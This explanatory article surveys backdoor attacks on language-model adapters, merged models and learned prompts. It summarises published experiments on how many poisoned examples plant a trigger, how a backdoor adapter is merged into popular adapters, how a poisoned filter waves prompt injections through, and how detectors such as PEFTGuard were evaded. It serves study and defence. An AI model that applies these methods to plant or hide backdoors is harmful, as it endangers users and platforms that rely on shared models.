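# Backdoors in merged models and fine-tuning adapters: attacks and defences

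## How adapters and merged models work, and what a backdoor is

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Without the trigger the model works normally, so ordinary testing seldom reveals the behaviour. Backdoors are a concern for generative models, which produce text or images, because many developers no longer train such a model from start to finish. Instead, they take a large pretrained model and attach small add-on files to it, or blend altered copies of it into one model. Strangers have trained these files and copies and put them online. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-alignment Against Large Language Models*, report that the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already has more than 160 blended descendants on Hugging Face, a popular platform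 for sharing models.

### Fine-tuning and adapters

Pretraining gives a model its general abilities by adjusting its weights, which are billions of numbers, as it trains on a very large body of text or images. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples, such as medical questions or drawings in one style, to make the model better at a narrower job. Full fine-tuning may change every weight, so it produces a file as large as the original. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, each fine-tuned copy takes up 350 gigabytes.

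Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) avoids the copying. The pretrained model, called the base model, stays frozen, and training adjusts only a small number of parameters. These parameters are stored in a small file, the adapter, which Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* describes as convenient to share, store and load. An adapter works only on top of the base model it was trained for.

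The best-known kind of adapter is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced for language models. Most of the weights in such a model sit in large matrices. A matrix W takes in a list of numbers x, which represents a piece of the input at some stage of processing, and puts out the product Wx. LoRA leaves W alone and adds a correction to the output h:

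h = Wx + (α/r) · BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Whoever trains the adapter sets r, the rank, far below d and k. The constant α scales the correction. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model is identical to the base model when training begins, and any later difference comes from training the adapter.

A LoRA adapter is small because of the shapes of its matrices. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of LoRA parameters for one matrix as the rank times the sum of the matrix's inputs and outputs. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a common size, holds 16,777,216 numbers. A LoRA adapter of rank 16 has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 for that matrix, about 0.8% as many. The saving over a whole model is usually greater, because the trainer can leave many matrices without a correction. Hu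 and colleagues adapted only two kinds of matrix in GPT-3, at rank 4, and cut the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

With LoRA, the product BA can change W in at most r independent directions, but this limit is less restrictive in practice than it sounds. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3 to learn a new task, even though its matrices allow 12,288 directions.

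A user can keep the adapter as a separate file or add the scaled product BA to W once and save the sum. The combined model runs as fast as the base model and looks like any other checkpoint (a saved set of model weights). Someone who knows which base model was used can subtract its weights to recover the correction.

Other PEFT methods don't change the weight matrices. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) proposed prompt tuning, which places a few trained vectors in front of the input, where they act like words outside the model's vocabulary. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) proposed prefix tuning, which places trained vectors in front of the model's internal activations at every layer.

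### Task vectors and merging

Subtracting the base model's weights from a fine-tuned model's weights, number by number, gives the task vector:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base

A task vector is the difference θ_fine-tuned − θ_base, where θ is all of a model's weights in one long list. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term and showed that simple arithmetic on task vectors has predictable effects on a model's behaviour. For a LoRA adapter, the task vector is (α/r)·BA in every matrix the adapter modifies and zero everywhere else.

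Merging combines several models fine-tuned from one base, without further training. In its general form,

θ_merged = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λ_Nτ_N

where each λ is a merging coefficient, the number that sets how strongly one task vector counts. The outcome is a single model that costs no more to run than any of its ingredients.

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey by Song and Zheng (2026), puts a common base first among the conditions for adding up weights to give a working model. The models must have the same architecture, or their weights would not line up. They should also descend from the same pretrained weights, because each internal unit then keeps roughly the same role in every model. Two networks trained separately from scratch may hold the same features in a different order, in which case averaging their weights mixes unrelated features. The models'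 weights should also be close together. For two trained models with weights θ₁ and θ₂ and a smooth loss (the measure of error that training reduces), the loss of their average exceeds the average of their losses by at most (L/8)·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where L bounds the curvature of the loss. Fine-tuning moves a model only a short way from its base, which keeps this excess small.

Four merging methods recur throughout the research on backdoors.

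Simple averaging takes the mean of the models' weights. With N models, each task vector has a coefficient of 1/N, so a merge of four models includes each one's changes at a quarter of their strength. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) averaged models fine-tuned for the same task with different training settings, and the average often beat the best single model.

Task Arithmetic, the method of Ilharco and colleagues, adds the task vectors and multiplies the sum by one coefficient, which the person merging picks by trying values on held-out data. With a single task vector and a coefficient of 1, the result is the fine-tuned model. A coefficient of 0.3 is a common choice regardless of how many models are merged, so the difference from averaging grows with the number of models. In a merge of ten, each task vector is multiplied by 0.3, whereas averaging would multiply it by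 0.1. The coefficient can also be negative. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an older language model, on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, which reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%.

TIES is designed to reduce interference, the loss of performance that occurs when task vectors change the same weight in opposite directions. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps. The method first trims each task vector, keeping the largest changes (typically the top 20%) and setting the rest to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes and takes the sign of the total. Finally, it averages only the changes with that sign and multiplies the result by a scaling coefficient. Suppose that, after trimming, three models change one weight by +0.5, −0.1 and −0.2. The total is +0.2, so the method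 keeps only the positive change, and the merged change is +0.5 before scaling. A simple average would have given about +0.07. Because the sign depends on the size of the changes, one model with a large change can outweigh two with small ones.

DARE, short for "drop and rescale", prepares task vectors for one of the other methods. It sets a random share p of each task vector's entries to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). If p is 0.9, nine entries in ten become zero and the others grow tenfold, which leaves the expected total unchanged. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports that dropping 90% of the changes, or 99% in the largest models, had little effect on performance. The paper attributes this to heavy redundancy in the changes made by fine-tuning. Without rescaling, dropping even 30% or 40% noticeably harmed performance.

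Merging also happens in places where nobody uses the word. People who generate images often switch on several LoRA adapters at once, perhaps one for a character and one for a drawing style, and give each a weight. Hugging Face's *Merge LoRAs*, a guide to its image-generation software, explains that the program joins the weighted matrices together. Leaving out the α/r scaling, the output of a layer becomes

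h = Wx + w₁B₁A₁x + w₂B₂A₂x

which is the merging formula with w₁ and w₂ as the coefficients. Some other ways of combining adapters are less faithful to the originals. Hugging Face's *PEFT welcomes new merging methods* describes a "linear" option that adds up the A matrices and the B matrices separately. With both weights at 1, the correction is then (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂), and multiplying this out yields B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ plus two further products, B₁A₂ and B₂A₁. Those two pair one author's matrix with the other's, and they exist in neither adapter alone.

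Whatever the merging method, people usually judge a merged model by its score on ordinary tasks. Ilharco and colleagues searched Hugging Face for checkpoints compatible with their own models and found 427. They tried adding each one's task vector and kept whichever did best on held-out data. This is a sensible way to find useful checkpoints, but held-out data almost never contains an attacker's trigger, so a checkpoint with a backdoor can score as well as a clean one.

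### What counts as a backdoor

An attacker plants a backdoor by slipping examples into the training data or by altering the training procedure. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) formally sets out the classical case, in which the model sorts images into categories. The model labels a clean image correctly, but when a small pattern covers part of it, the model gives the label the attacker chose. The pattern is called the trigger, and the wrong label is the payload, the behaviour that the trigger switches on.

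Generative models allow a wider range of payloads, including a fixed sentence, insecure program code or a forbidden picture. Much of the work on language models concerns one payload, compliance with harmful requests that developers train their models to refuse. Chen and colleagues use the term "backdoor unalignment" to mean that a model answers these requests when the trigger is present and otherwise still refuses them.

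The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the payload. It is informative only when compared with the same share for inputs without the trigger. Suppose a model answers 180 of 200 harmful requests with the trigger and 6 without it. The rates are 90% and 3%, and the gap indicates a backdoor. If the model answers 170 without the trigger, the 90% is little evidence of a backdoor, since the model complies with most harmful requests anyway. A third measure, performance on ordinary tasks, shows whether the model is good enough for people to want to use it. The success rates are more reliable when the payload is a fixed sentence, which a program can check for exactly, than when a human or another model must decide whether an answer is harmful, because judges differ.

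Malware in a model file is one of three other problems that resemble backdoors. Microsoft's February 2026 research on backdoor detection distinguishes tampering with the code around a model from tampering with its weights. Malicious code can run on the user's computer as soon as the file loads, and ordinary malware scanners look for it. A backdoor in the weights consists of numbers like the others in the file and runs no code. A file format that can hold only numbers therefore keeps out malicious code but not backdoors.

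A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training should prevent. It exploits a weakness that nobody planted, and it does not change the model's weights. An attacker plants a backdoor earlier, during training, and a later prompt only has to contain the trigger to activate it.

A backdoor can also be confused with a general loss of safety training. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals generally, sometimes against the trainer's wishes. Such a model may be dangerous, but it answers harmful requests with or without a trigger, so a tester who tries a few will notice. The success rate without the trigger distinguishes the two, and a study that omits it has not shown that its model has a backdoor.

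### Four routes into a model

The most direct way to plant a backdoor is to publish a poisoned adapter. The attacker chooses the adapter's training examples, its rank and the matrices it modifies, then publishes it with a description of some useful skill or attractive style. The attacker does not control the base model, the strength at which the user applies the adapter, or any other adapters the user runs with it. The user can inspect every number in A and B, the public base model, and the behaviour of the two together, but does not have the training data, the trigger, or a clean version of the adapter for comparison.

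Alternatively, the attacker publishes a complete fine-tuned checkpoint, and someone merges it. Zhang and colleagues describe two settings for this, a public platform and a joint project in which several companies each contribute a model trained on private data. The attacker controls only that checkpoint, not the other models, the merging method or the coefficients. A small coefficient shrinks the malicious changes along with the useful ones, so merging often weakens a backdoor that the attacker did not design to survive it. The person merging can test the checkpoint beforehand, subtract the base model from it to get its task vector, and test the merged model. Someone who downloads only the merged model has just the combined weights, and cannot separate them into the original models without knowing what those were.

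A merging-conditional backdoor stays inactive in each separate model and works only after merging. In one version the attacker supplies all of the models, which Chen and colleagues consider less realistic. Their own attack requires control of only one model, and the attacker doesn't need to know which models the victim will add, which merging method the victim will use or what checks a platform runs. The victim can inspect every part as closely as on the other routes, but behavioural tests of the parts find nothing because the separate models refuse harmful requests with and without the trigger. A test of the merged model could find the backdoor if it happened to include the trigger, but the platform that hosts the parts cannot run that test because the merged model does not exist until the user makes it.

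On the last route, the backdoor is already in the base model and the user supplies the adapter. The attacker controls the base model's training, or a later stage of it, but not what the user does next. The user knows the adapter's training data and has no reason to distrust it. But LoRA leaves W frozen, so all of the base model's original weights, including the malicious ones, remain in the sum. The base model is also harder to inspect than a fine-tuned part, because there may be no trusted earlier version to subtract from it. Microsoft points to experiments in which Anthropic, an AI developer, put backdoored language models through several kinds of safety training and failed to remove the hidden behaviour. A user who trains an adapter to summarise contracts or draw in watercolour is not even trying to remove a backdoor, though the training might still disturb one by accident.

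## Backdoors planted in a single language-model adapter

An attacker who publishes an adapter needs it to perform its advertised task well, or few people will use it. Attackers therefore usually train the adapter on a mix of ordinary examples, which teach the task, and poisoned ones, which contain the trigger and give the payload as the correct answer.

### How one adapter learns two behaviours

Training adjusts an adapter to reduce its average error over all the examples, both ordinary and poisoned. The error is lowest when the adapter produces the payload if the trigger is present and does its normal task otherwise, because ignoring the trigger gets the poisoned examples wrong and always producing the payload gets the ordinary ones wrong. Ordinary training on this mixture can therefore produce a backdoor.

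The form of a LoRA correction makes this easy to picture. Leaving out the scaling, the correction is a sum with one term for each unit of rank:

BAx = (a₁·x)b₁ + (a₂·x)b₂ + … + (a_r·x)b_r

where a₁ is the first row of A, b₁ is the first column of B, and so on. The number a₁·x measures how strongly the input x shows a certain pattern, and b₁ is the change the adapter makes in response. If a row gives nearly zero on ordinary text and a large number on text with the trigger, the matching column can produce the payload and leave ordinary text almost untouched. Real adapters are less tidy. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, looked for backdoors concentrated in a few dominant directions and instead found slightly larger changes spread over many matrices.

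Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, using Llama-2-7B, an open-weight language model from Meta. They poisoned a coding adapter trained on about 20,000 examples and a maths adapter trained on about 800. Only 1% to 2% of the examples were poisoned, or roughly 8 to 16 for the maths adapter. One payload was to mention a particular company when asked about a different one. The coding adapter did so in 85% of its answers to such questions and the maths adapter in 92.5%, while the clean adapters never did. The second payload was to speak negatively about a named politician. Another language model rated how positive the answers were, from 0 to 100, and the rating fell from 73 to 30 for the coding adapter and from 76 to 32 for the maths adapter.

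Poisoning hardly changed the adapters' advertised skills. On a maths benchmark, the base model scored 27.7%, the clean adapter 30.2%, and the two poisoned adapters 29.3% and 29.9%. On a coding benchmark, the clean adapter scored 19.8% and the poisoned ones 22.0% and 19.4%. But the clean adapters had improved on the base model by less than three points, so these benchmarks left little room to detect a loss.

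### Where the backdoor sits

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. The attention part passes information between words using four matrices called query, key, value and output. The feed-forward part then processes each word's representation separately. A LoRA adapter can modify either part or both.

Liu and colleagues deleted the poisoned maths adapter's corrections to one kind of matrix at a time, without retraining. Deleting the feed-forward corrections cut the company mentions from 92.5% to 35%, while deleting any one of the four attention corrections left them between 75% and 95%. The maths score without the feed-forward corrections was still above 30%, so this adapter's maths skill did not depend on the corrections that mattered most to the backdoor. The result for tone was less clear, because the rating rose from 32 to 69 without the feed-forward corrections but also rose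 to 63 without the value corrections and to 59 without the output corrections.

Lelle tested the same idea by running a clean and a poisoned adapter on the same 30 inputs containing the trigger and copying some of the clean adapter's activations into the poisoned one. Copying the feed-forward outputs of four neighbouring layers in the second half of the model reduced the attack success rate from 73% to 3%. Copying attention values instead left it at 47% or higher, whichever four neighbouring layers were used. The experiment used only one pair of adapters, but it is stronger evidence than a comparison of weights because it tests how changing the suspected part affects behaviour.

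Deleting every adapter's feed-forward corrections would not be a safe general remedy. A 35% attack success rate is still high, other skills may need those corrections, and the attacker chooses which matrices the adapter modifies.

### One backdoor for many adapters

If skill and backdoor are nearly separate, an attacker does not have to train them together. Liu and colleagues trained one adapter on poisoned examples alone and combined it with a clean maths adapter using the "linear" option, which adds the A matrices and the B matrices separately. The combined adapter mentioned the company in 90% of answers to triggered questions and scored 29.9% on maths. The tone payload had a weaker effect, with a rating of 51.

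Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRATK*, developed this into a large-scale attack. They raise a practical objection to much backdoor research: few people have a reason to download a stranger's language model when well-known developers offer tested ones. Adapters are different because they are small, quick to try and often made for one narrow interest. An attacker can therefore train a backdoor once for each base model, merge it into copies of adapters that people already want, and upload the results.

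The experiments covered three payloads: complying with harmful requests, answering negatively, and refusing to answer. The useful adapters answered commonsense questions, answered medical exam questions or wrote short programs. The table shows the results of merging in a backdoor adapter that modifies only the feed-forward matrices.

| Base model | Task | Clean adapter's score | Score after merging | Attack success rate |
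|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Commonsense | 87.5% | 84.8% | 95.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Medicine | 65.0% | 62.7% | 98.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Coding | 43.7% | 34.9% | 99.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Commonsense | 86.2% | 84.4% | 83.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Medicine | 60.0% | 53.3% | 98.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Coding | 34.3% | 19.7% | 98.5% |

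The two models had different combinations of triggers, so their success rates are not strictly comparable. On a third, larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a variant of the method reached a success rate of about 97% on both medicine and coding. These results appear with task scores but without the rate at which the backdoor activates on prompts that lack the trigger, so they do not show how selective it is.

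Some skills survived better than others. The commonsense adapters lost two or three points, but the coding adapters lost a fifth of their score on Llama and more than two fifths on Mistral. Training on a mixture of coding and poisoned examples from the start lowered the coding score further, to 16.9% on Llama. *JailbreakLoRA* likewise reports that the hidden and advertised goals tend to interfere with each other during training. The near-separation found in 2024 therefore does not always hold. It held well for multiple-choice questions but poorly for writing programs, where one wrong symbol can spoil an answer.

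The list of matrices an adapter modifies could reveal such a merge. Many shared adapters modify only the query and value matrices, and adding a feed-forward backdoor to one of them produces a combination that hardly any harmless adapter has. A platform could easily flag this combination. But *LoRATK* also describes a variant that modifies the remaining matrices too, which gives the merged adapter one of the most common layouts. On the Llama commonsense adapters, this variant's average success rate was within a tenth of a point of the feed-forward backdoor's, so the check would catch only careless attackers.

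Moving an adapter to a different base model gives some accidental protection against backdoors. When Liu and colleagues put their Llama-2 adapters on Llama-2-chat, a safety-trained version, the share of company mentions fell from 92.5% to 60% for the maths adapter and from 85% to 15% for the coding adapter. The clean coding adapter also stopped being useful on Llama-2-chat, which scored higher without it.

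### How few poisoned examples are enough

Lelle measured how the success rate grows with the number of poisoned examples. The adapter turned a small language model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, into a security filter. The filter labels prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, which are texts written to override an AI system's instructions. The payload was to label an injection as harmless. A developer might install such a filter to protect an application, and anyone who knew the trigger could get past it.

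The clean training set had 546 examples, and Lelle added poisoned ones without removing any. With ten or fewer, the backdoor practically never worked. The average success rate was 31% with 15 poisoned examples, 56% with 19, 92% with 23 (about 4% of the training set) and 100% with 25. The filter's accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed close to 95% throughout, so a standard accuracy test would not have distinguished a poisoned adapter from a clean one.

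In the middle of this range, chance had a large effect. Lelle trained three adapters for each number of poisoned examples from 15 to 24, each with a different random seed. With 22 poisoned examples, the average success rate was 69%, lower than with 20 or 21, and the standard deviation was 22 points. Lelle attributes the variation to which examples each run happened to poison. That is plausible, but the seed also set the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data, so the experiment cannot separate the three causes. The variation does little to protect defenders, because an attacker can train several adapters, test them all and publish the one that works best.

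The larger Qwen 2.5 7B needed fewer examples. With five, the average success rate was 26%, and individual runs ranged from 3% to 58%. The rate rose to 66% with seven examples and 96% with 15, which made up 2.7% of the training set. On Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from another family, 25 examples worked well in two runs, but the success rate in the third was only about 30%. All these adapters had rank 16, and a lower rank weakened the attack.

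The percentage of poisoned examples that makes a dataset dangerous depends on the model, the payload and the trigger. An attacker who trains the adapter personally needs to keep that percentage small only to protect the advertised skill. The low figures matter more to honest trainers who collect examples from the internet, because a few dozen poisoned examples in a small dataset could be enough to plant a backdoor.

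### Which other inputs set the backdoor off

A model may learn a different trigger from the one the attacker writes into the training data. If every poisoned example begins with the same phrase and no ordinary example contains anything like it, a rule that responds to a single word of the phrase fits the data just as well as one that responds to the whole phrase.

Lelle's trigger was a short phrase citing a section of one document in a numbered series of internet standards. The model learned to respond to the name of the series, which Lelle calls token-level generalisation (a token is a word or piece of a word that the model processes as one unit). Lelle had expected it to learn the general pattern of a technical authority followed by a section number, and tested this with 42 different opening phrases. With 50 poisoned examples in training, citations of other documents in the same series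 set off the backdoor 96% of the time, and 90% when the section number was left out. Citations of other standards with the same structure set it off only 17% of the time, and random rare phrases 3%.

The response to other documents in the series developed gradually. With 20 poisoned examples, the exact phrase triggered the backdoor 53% of the time and the other documents did so 26% of the time. With 25 examples, the rates were 100% and 92%.

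Llama 3.2 1B was trained on the same data but learned a different rule, responding to the first word of the phrase, a common preposition. In the two runs where the attack worked well, openings that began with the same letters set off the backdoor 84% to 90% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for other openings. One of these openings was a nonsense phrase meant as a harmless control. Its first word begins with the same token as the trigger, and the phrase set off the backdoor 85% to 90% of the time. Lelle cannot yet explain why the two models learned to respond to different words.

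A second trigger on Qwen 1.5B, about twice as long and mostly common words, gave a third pattern. Its success rate averaged 79% with 25 poisoned examples. Close variants of the phrase activated the backdoor 58% to 70% of the time, and no other tested input did so more than about 3% of the time. Without a single rare word to rely on, the model seems to have learned a combination of several words. The wording of a trigger therefore affects both how reliably the backdoor works and how likely a tester is to find it by accident.

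### Testing for an unknown trigger

Testers can use this spread to related inputs to detect a backdoor. Lelle built a detector that places each of 21 opening phrases in front of known prompt injections and records how often the filter classifies them as harmless. The detector subtracts the average of these rates from the highest. For a clean adapter, the highest rate was 2% and the average almost zero, a gap of about two points. For an adapter trained with 20 poisoned examples, the rates were 53% and 9%, a gap of 44 points. The average is also useful, because a backdoor that responds to many phrases raises it.

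Lelle set the alarm thresholds using four clean adapters and 30 poisoned ones. When the test phrases included some related to the trigger, the detector caught all 30 with no false alarms, even if the exact trigger was absent. Without related phrases, it caught 25 using the gap and 26 using the average. The adapters it missed all had fewer than 20 poisoned examples, and their backdoors were unreliable anyway. The same thresholds gave correct results on small sets of adapters for Qwen 7B and Llama 1B. However, four clean adapters is a small sample, and harmless adapters trained in other ways might score higher and cause false alarms.

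The detector was unreliable for the longer trigger when the tests included neither that phrase nor its variants. A clean adapter then had a larger gap than two of the three poisoned ones. The average worked slightly better, flagging two of the poisoned adapters, while the third scored at the threshold. A tester who does not know the trigger cannot tell beforehand whether the test phrases are close enough to it.

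Lelle also tried to detect backdoors from the weights alone. The method measures the size of the correction BA in each matrix, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, and then how much those sizes vary across the adapter. On Qwen 1.5B, each of the 30 poisoned adapters varied more than any of the four clean ones. On Qwen 7B, a poisoned adapter scored higher than a clean one in only about 65% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%, and the random seed changed the statistic more than the poisoning did. On Llama 1B the statistic failed, but the average size of the corrections separated three poisoned adapters from three clean ones. The behavioural test therefore transferred better across models, provided its phrases were close to the trigger.

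### Poisoning an adapter without its training data

An attacker who wants to copy someone else's adapter usually lacks its training data. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) surveyed 311 shared adapters and found that the training data for about 89% of them was not fully public. Their attack shows that keeping this data private offers little protection.

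The attacker uses a language model to write inputs suited to the adapter's task and treats the adapter's own answers as correct. For a general chatbot adapter, about 1,500 of these examples were enough, roughly 3% of the original dataset's size. The attacker then trains a heavily poisoned adapter on this substitute data and blends it with the original, keeping more of the original in the parts that most affect the advertised task. Changing the proportions lets the attacker favour either a higher success rate or fewer accidental activations without retraining.

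Chen, Sun and colleagues tried the attack on six public adapters. They also reported the false trigger rate (the share of inputs without the full trigger that still produce the payload), which many earlier studies left out.

| Adapter's task | Type of trigger | Attack success rate | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether answers are safe | Fixed sentence | 82.4% | 6.8% |
| Hiding personal information | Fixed sentence | 76.6% | 18.2% |
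| Writing Russian satirical news | Fixed phrase | 94.0% | 13.8% |
| Writing database queries | Fixed sentence | 94.5% | 25.8% |
| General chat | Topic | 78.2% | 34.5% |
| Medical advice | Topic | 67.1% | 33.8% |

The poisoned adapters performed about as well as the originals, and the safety judge and the privacy adapter scored slightly higher. The study tested PEFTGuard, a program that classifies adapters from their weights, on poisoned versions of four adapters, and it flagged none of them.

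When the trigger was present, the database adapter wrote a command that deletes a database table instead of the query the user had asked for. It also did this on about a quarter of the inputs without the full trigger. Some of those inputs contained part of the trigger, so the rate in everyday use could be lower. A developer who saw even one unrequested deletion would probably stop using the adapter, but a subtler flaw would be harder to notice.

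Topic triggers are harder to detect than fixed sentences, but they are also set off by mistake more often. Chen, Sun and colleagues showed 34 people sets of five texts and asked them to pick the one containing a trigger, judging only by how natural each text seemed. The participants found the privacy adapter's fixed sentence 97% of the time, and 44% of the time after the researchers had reworded it to fit its surroundings. With topic triggers, they did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. LLMScan, which examines a model's internal computations as it runs, identified 72% of the poisoned cases for the safety adapter and 89% for the privacy adapter, but only 22% and 25% for the two adapters with topic triggers. Topic triggers look natural because people ask about those topics anyway. Topics also have vague boundaries, which helps explain why these triggers have the highest false trigger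 rates in the table.

### When the trigger is a topic

An adapter that writes unfavourably about one politician may have a backdoor with that politician as the trigger, or it may be negative about politicians in general, or about everything. Its answers about that politician alone cannot show which explanation is right. The tone experiment of Liu and colleagues has this weakness because it compares a poisoned adapter with a clean one on questions about the chosen politician, but does not report how the poisoned adapter writes about anyone else.

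The chatbot adapter in the study by Chen, Sun and colleagues had a similar payload. When they simply continued training the public adapter on poisoned examples, it gave hostile answers to 86% of questions about the chosen politician and 78% of questions about other subjects. The gap is only 8 points, so the adapter had mostly learned to be hostile regardless of the subject. With their own method, the adapter gave hostile answers to 78% of questions about the politician and 35% of questions about other subjects. This larger gap is much better evidence of a conditional behaviour, although an adapter that is hostile on a third of other questions is not well hidden.

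The choice of comparison topics also affects the result, because the payload appeared less often as the substitute topics became less similar to the original. A tester who compares the politician only with cooking or football could mistake a general bias against politicians for a narrow trigger. Comparing the politician only with their closest colleagues risks the opposite error, because a planted behaviour may have spread to them. A sensible test includes both near and distant topics to show how quickly the behaviour fades as similarity decreases.

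The base model also needs testing, since it may already treat the topics differently. Suppose the adapter's answers get a positivity rating of 30 for the politician and 70 for comparable politicians, while the base model's answers get 64 and 72. The gap is 40 points with the adapter and 8 without it, so the adapter accounts for 32. If the base model's ratings had been 34 and 72, the adapter would have added only 2 points.

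It is reasonable to call a topic a trigger when the adapter causes the model's behaviour to change sharply at the topic's edge. A secret phrase usually works only for someone who knows it, but any user can set off a topic trigger by asking an ordinary question. A tester who happens to think of the topic can find the trigger just as easily.

Intent is harder to establish. An honest trainer who used one-sided articles about a politician could produce the same sharp change unintentionally, and the adapter's answers would look no different. The training data might show what happened, but most adapters come without it. A user can reject the adapter for its slanted answers without knowing the motive, but a platform needs more evidence than those answers to accuse the publisher of an attack.

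## Low rank, prompt tuning and backdoors already in the base model

Attacks on single adapters show that an adapter can hold a backdoor even though it changes very little of the model. A low rank could still make a backdoor harder to plant, and LoRA does offer some resistance. However, training a clean LoRA adapter usually doesn't remove a backdoor that the base model already contains.

### Does low rank make a backdoor harder to plant?

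Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same poisoned data. Their theory starts from the gradient, which gives the direction in weight space that changes the model's output for one example fastest. The neural tangent kernel is the inner product of the gradients for two examples:

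K(x, x′) = ∇F(x) · ∇F(x′)

A large value means that a training step on one example also changes the model's output for the other. A backdoor needs a value near zero between a sentence with the trigger and the same sentence without it, so that the model can learn a new response to the first without changing its response to the second.

The kernel normally changes during training, which makes it hard to analyse. It stays constant in an infinitely wide network, so Liang and colleagues assume infinite width and compare LoRA with full fine-tuning at the start of training. They first let the two methods differ in only one layer, then extend the argument to all linear layers and to attention.

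At the start, B is zero, so only changes to B can affect the output, and B receives the input as Ax, a list of r numbers. The kernel for full fine-tuning contains the product x·x′ of a layer's inputs, while LoRA's contains x·(AᵀA)x′. The matrix AᵀA has at most r non-zero eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches its independent directions). Each is about nσ², where n is the number of inputs to the layer and σ² is the variance of A's random starting values. Standard software sets σ² to 1/(3n), so each eigenvalue is about one third. In a layer with 1,024 inputs, full fine-tuning can therefore use 1,024 directions at full strength, while a rank-8 adapter starts with eight at a third of that strength.

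Liang and colleagues then use information geometry, which studies how sharply a model's predictions respond to small changes in its trainable parameters. Two summary measures of that response are lower for LoRA whenever the rank is below n and σ² is below 1/n. The difference disappears when the rank is n and σ² is 1/n, because the two kernels are then the same. They infer that LoRA leaves less room to separate triggered inputs from clean ones, and so resists backdoors. They expect the same simpler geometry to make LoRA more vulnerable to untargeted poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data to degrade the model's general performance.

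This does not prove that LoRA resists backdoors. The step from the two measures to real attacks is informal, and A does change in real training. One measure also equates the logarithm of a determinant with the sum of the eigenvalues, but that logarithm equals the sum of the eigenvalues' logarithms. The theory is more useful as a source of predictions to test.

The main tests used BERT-large on six binary classification tasks and repeated each run five times. LoRA classified triggered texts more accurately than full fine-tuning on most tasks, by up to 30%, and about equally well on a grammar task. When the researchers flipped training labels at random instead, LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning, and the gap widened as they flipped more labels.

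LoRA's effect varied across four further backdoor attacks. When the trigger was a writing style, accuracy on triggered texts was 75% after full fine-tuning and 86% after LoRA. When the trigger was in the instruction, LoRA made almost no difference. Accuracy was 51% after full fine-tuning and 53% after LoRA, and both models gave the attacker's label to nearly every text.

Liang and colleagues also varied the rank from 4 to 512. Higher ranks made backdoors more effective and untargeted poisoning less harmful, as the theory predicts, and Lelle likewise found that a lower rank weakened the attack. However, Liang and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for low-rank LoRA than for high-rank LoRA, so their comparison does not isolate the effect of rank. Smaller starting values in A also reduced the backdoor's effect, but when they drew those values in two other ways, the reduction was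 small or within the variation between runs. Contrary to the theory, the starting values hardly affected untargeted poisoning, which Liang and colleagues attribute to the weights moving during training.

The only test on a generative model used Llama-3.2-3B and three backdoor attacks that make it comply with harmful requests. The backdoors worked 87% to 93% of the time after full fine-tuning and 85% to 89% after LoRA. The reported percentages are all consistent with a test of 99 prompts, in which case the differences between full fine-tuning and LoRA would be six, four and two prompts. Without repeated runs, this is weak evidence that LoRA offers any advantage, and it did not protect the model, since every attack still worked at least 85% of the time.

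Choosing the lowest rank that works for the task may still help an honest trainer whose data contains a few poisoned examples, but it does not constrain an attacker who publishes an adapter, because the attacker can choose a higher rank.

### Backdoors in learned prompts

Prompt tuning leaves every weight of the base model unchanged, but a learned prompt can still carry a backdoor. In *PoisonPrompt*, Yao, Lou and Qin (2023) considered a market in which specialists train prompts and sell them to companies that run language models. They tested soft prompts, made of trained vectors, and hard prompts, made of four ordinary tokens.

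Yao and colleagues trained the prompt on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples while searching for trigger words that worked well with it. The payload is a set of words that the model gives as its answer. They chose these from words that already had a high probability under the model, because a prompt of a few tokens can do little to make an unlikely answer likely.

The experiments covered six classification tasks on BERT, the similar model RoBERTa, and the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The attack succeeded 97% to 100% of the time with soft prompts. With hard prompts it succeeded 90% to 100% of the time, even on one task where they classified only 41% to 47% of clean inputs correctly. Accuracy on clean inputs was less than ten points lower than with clean prompts.

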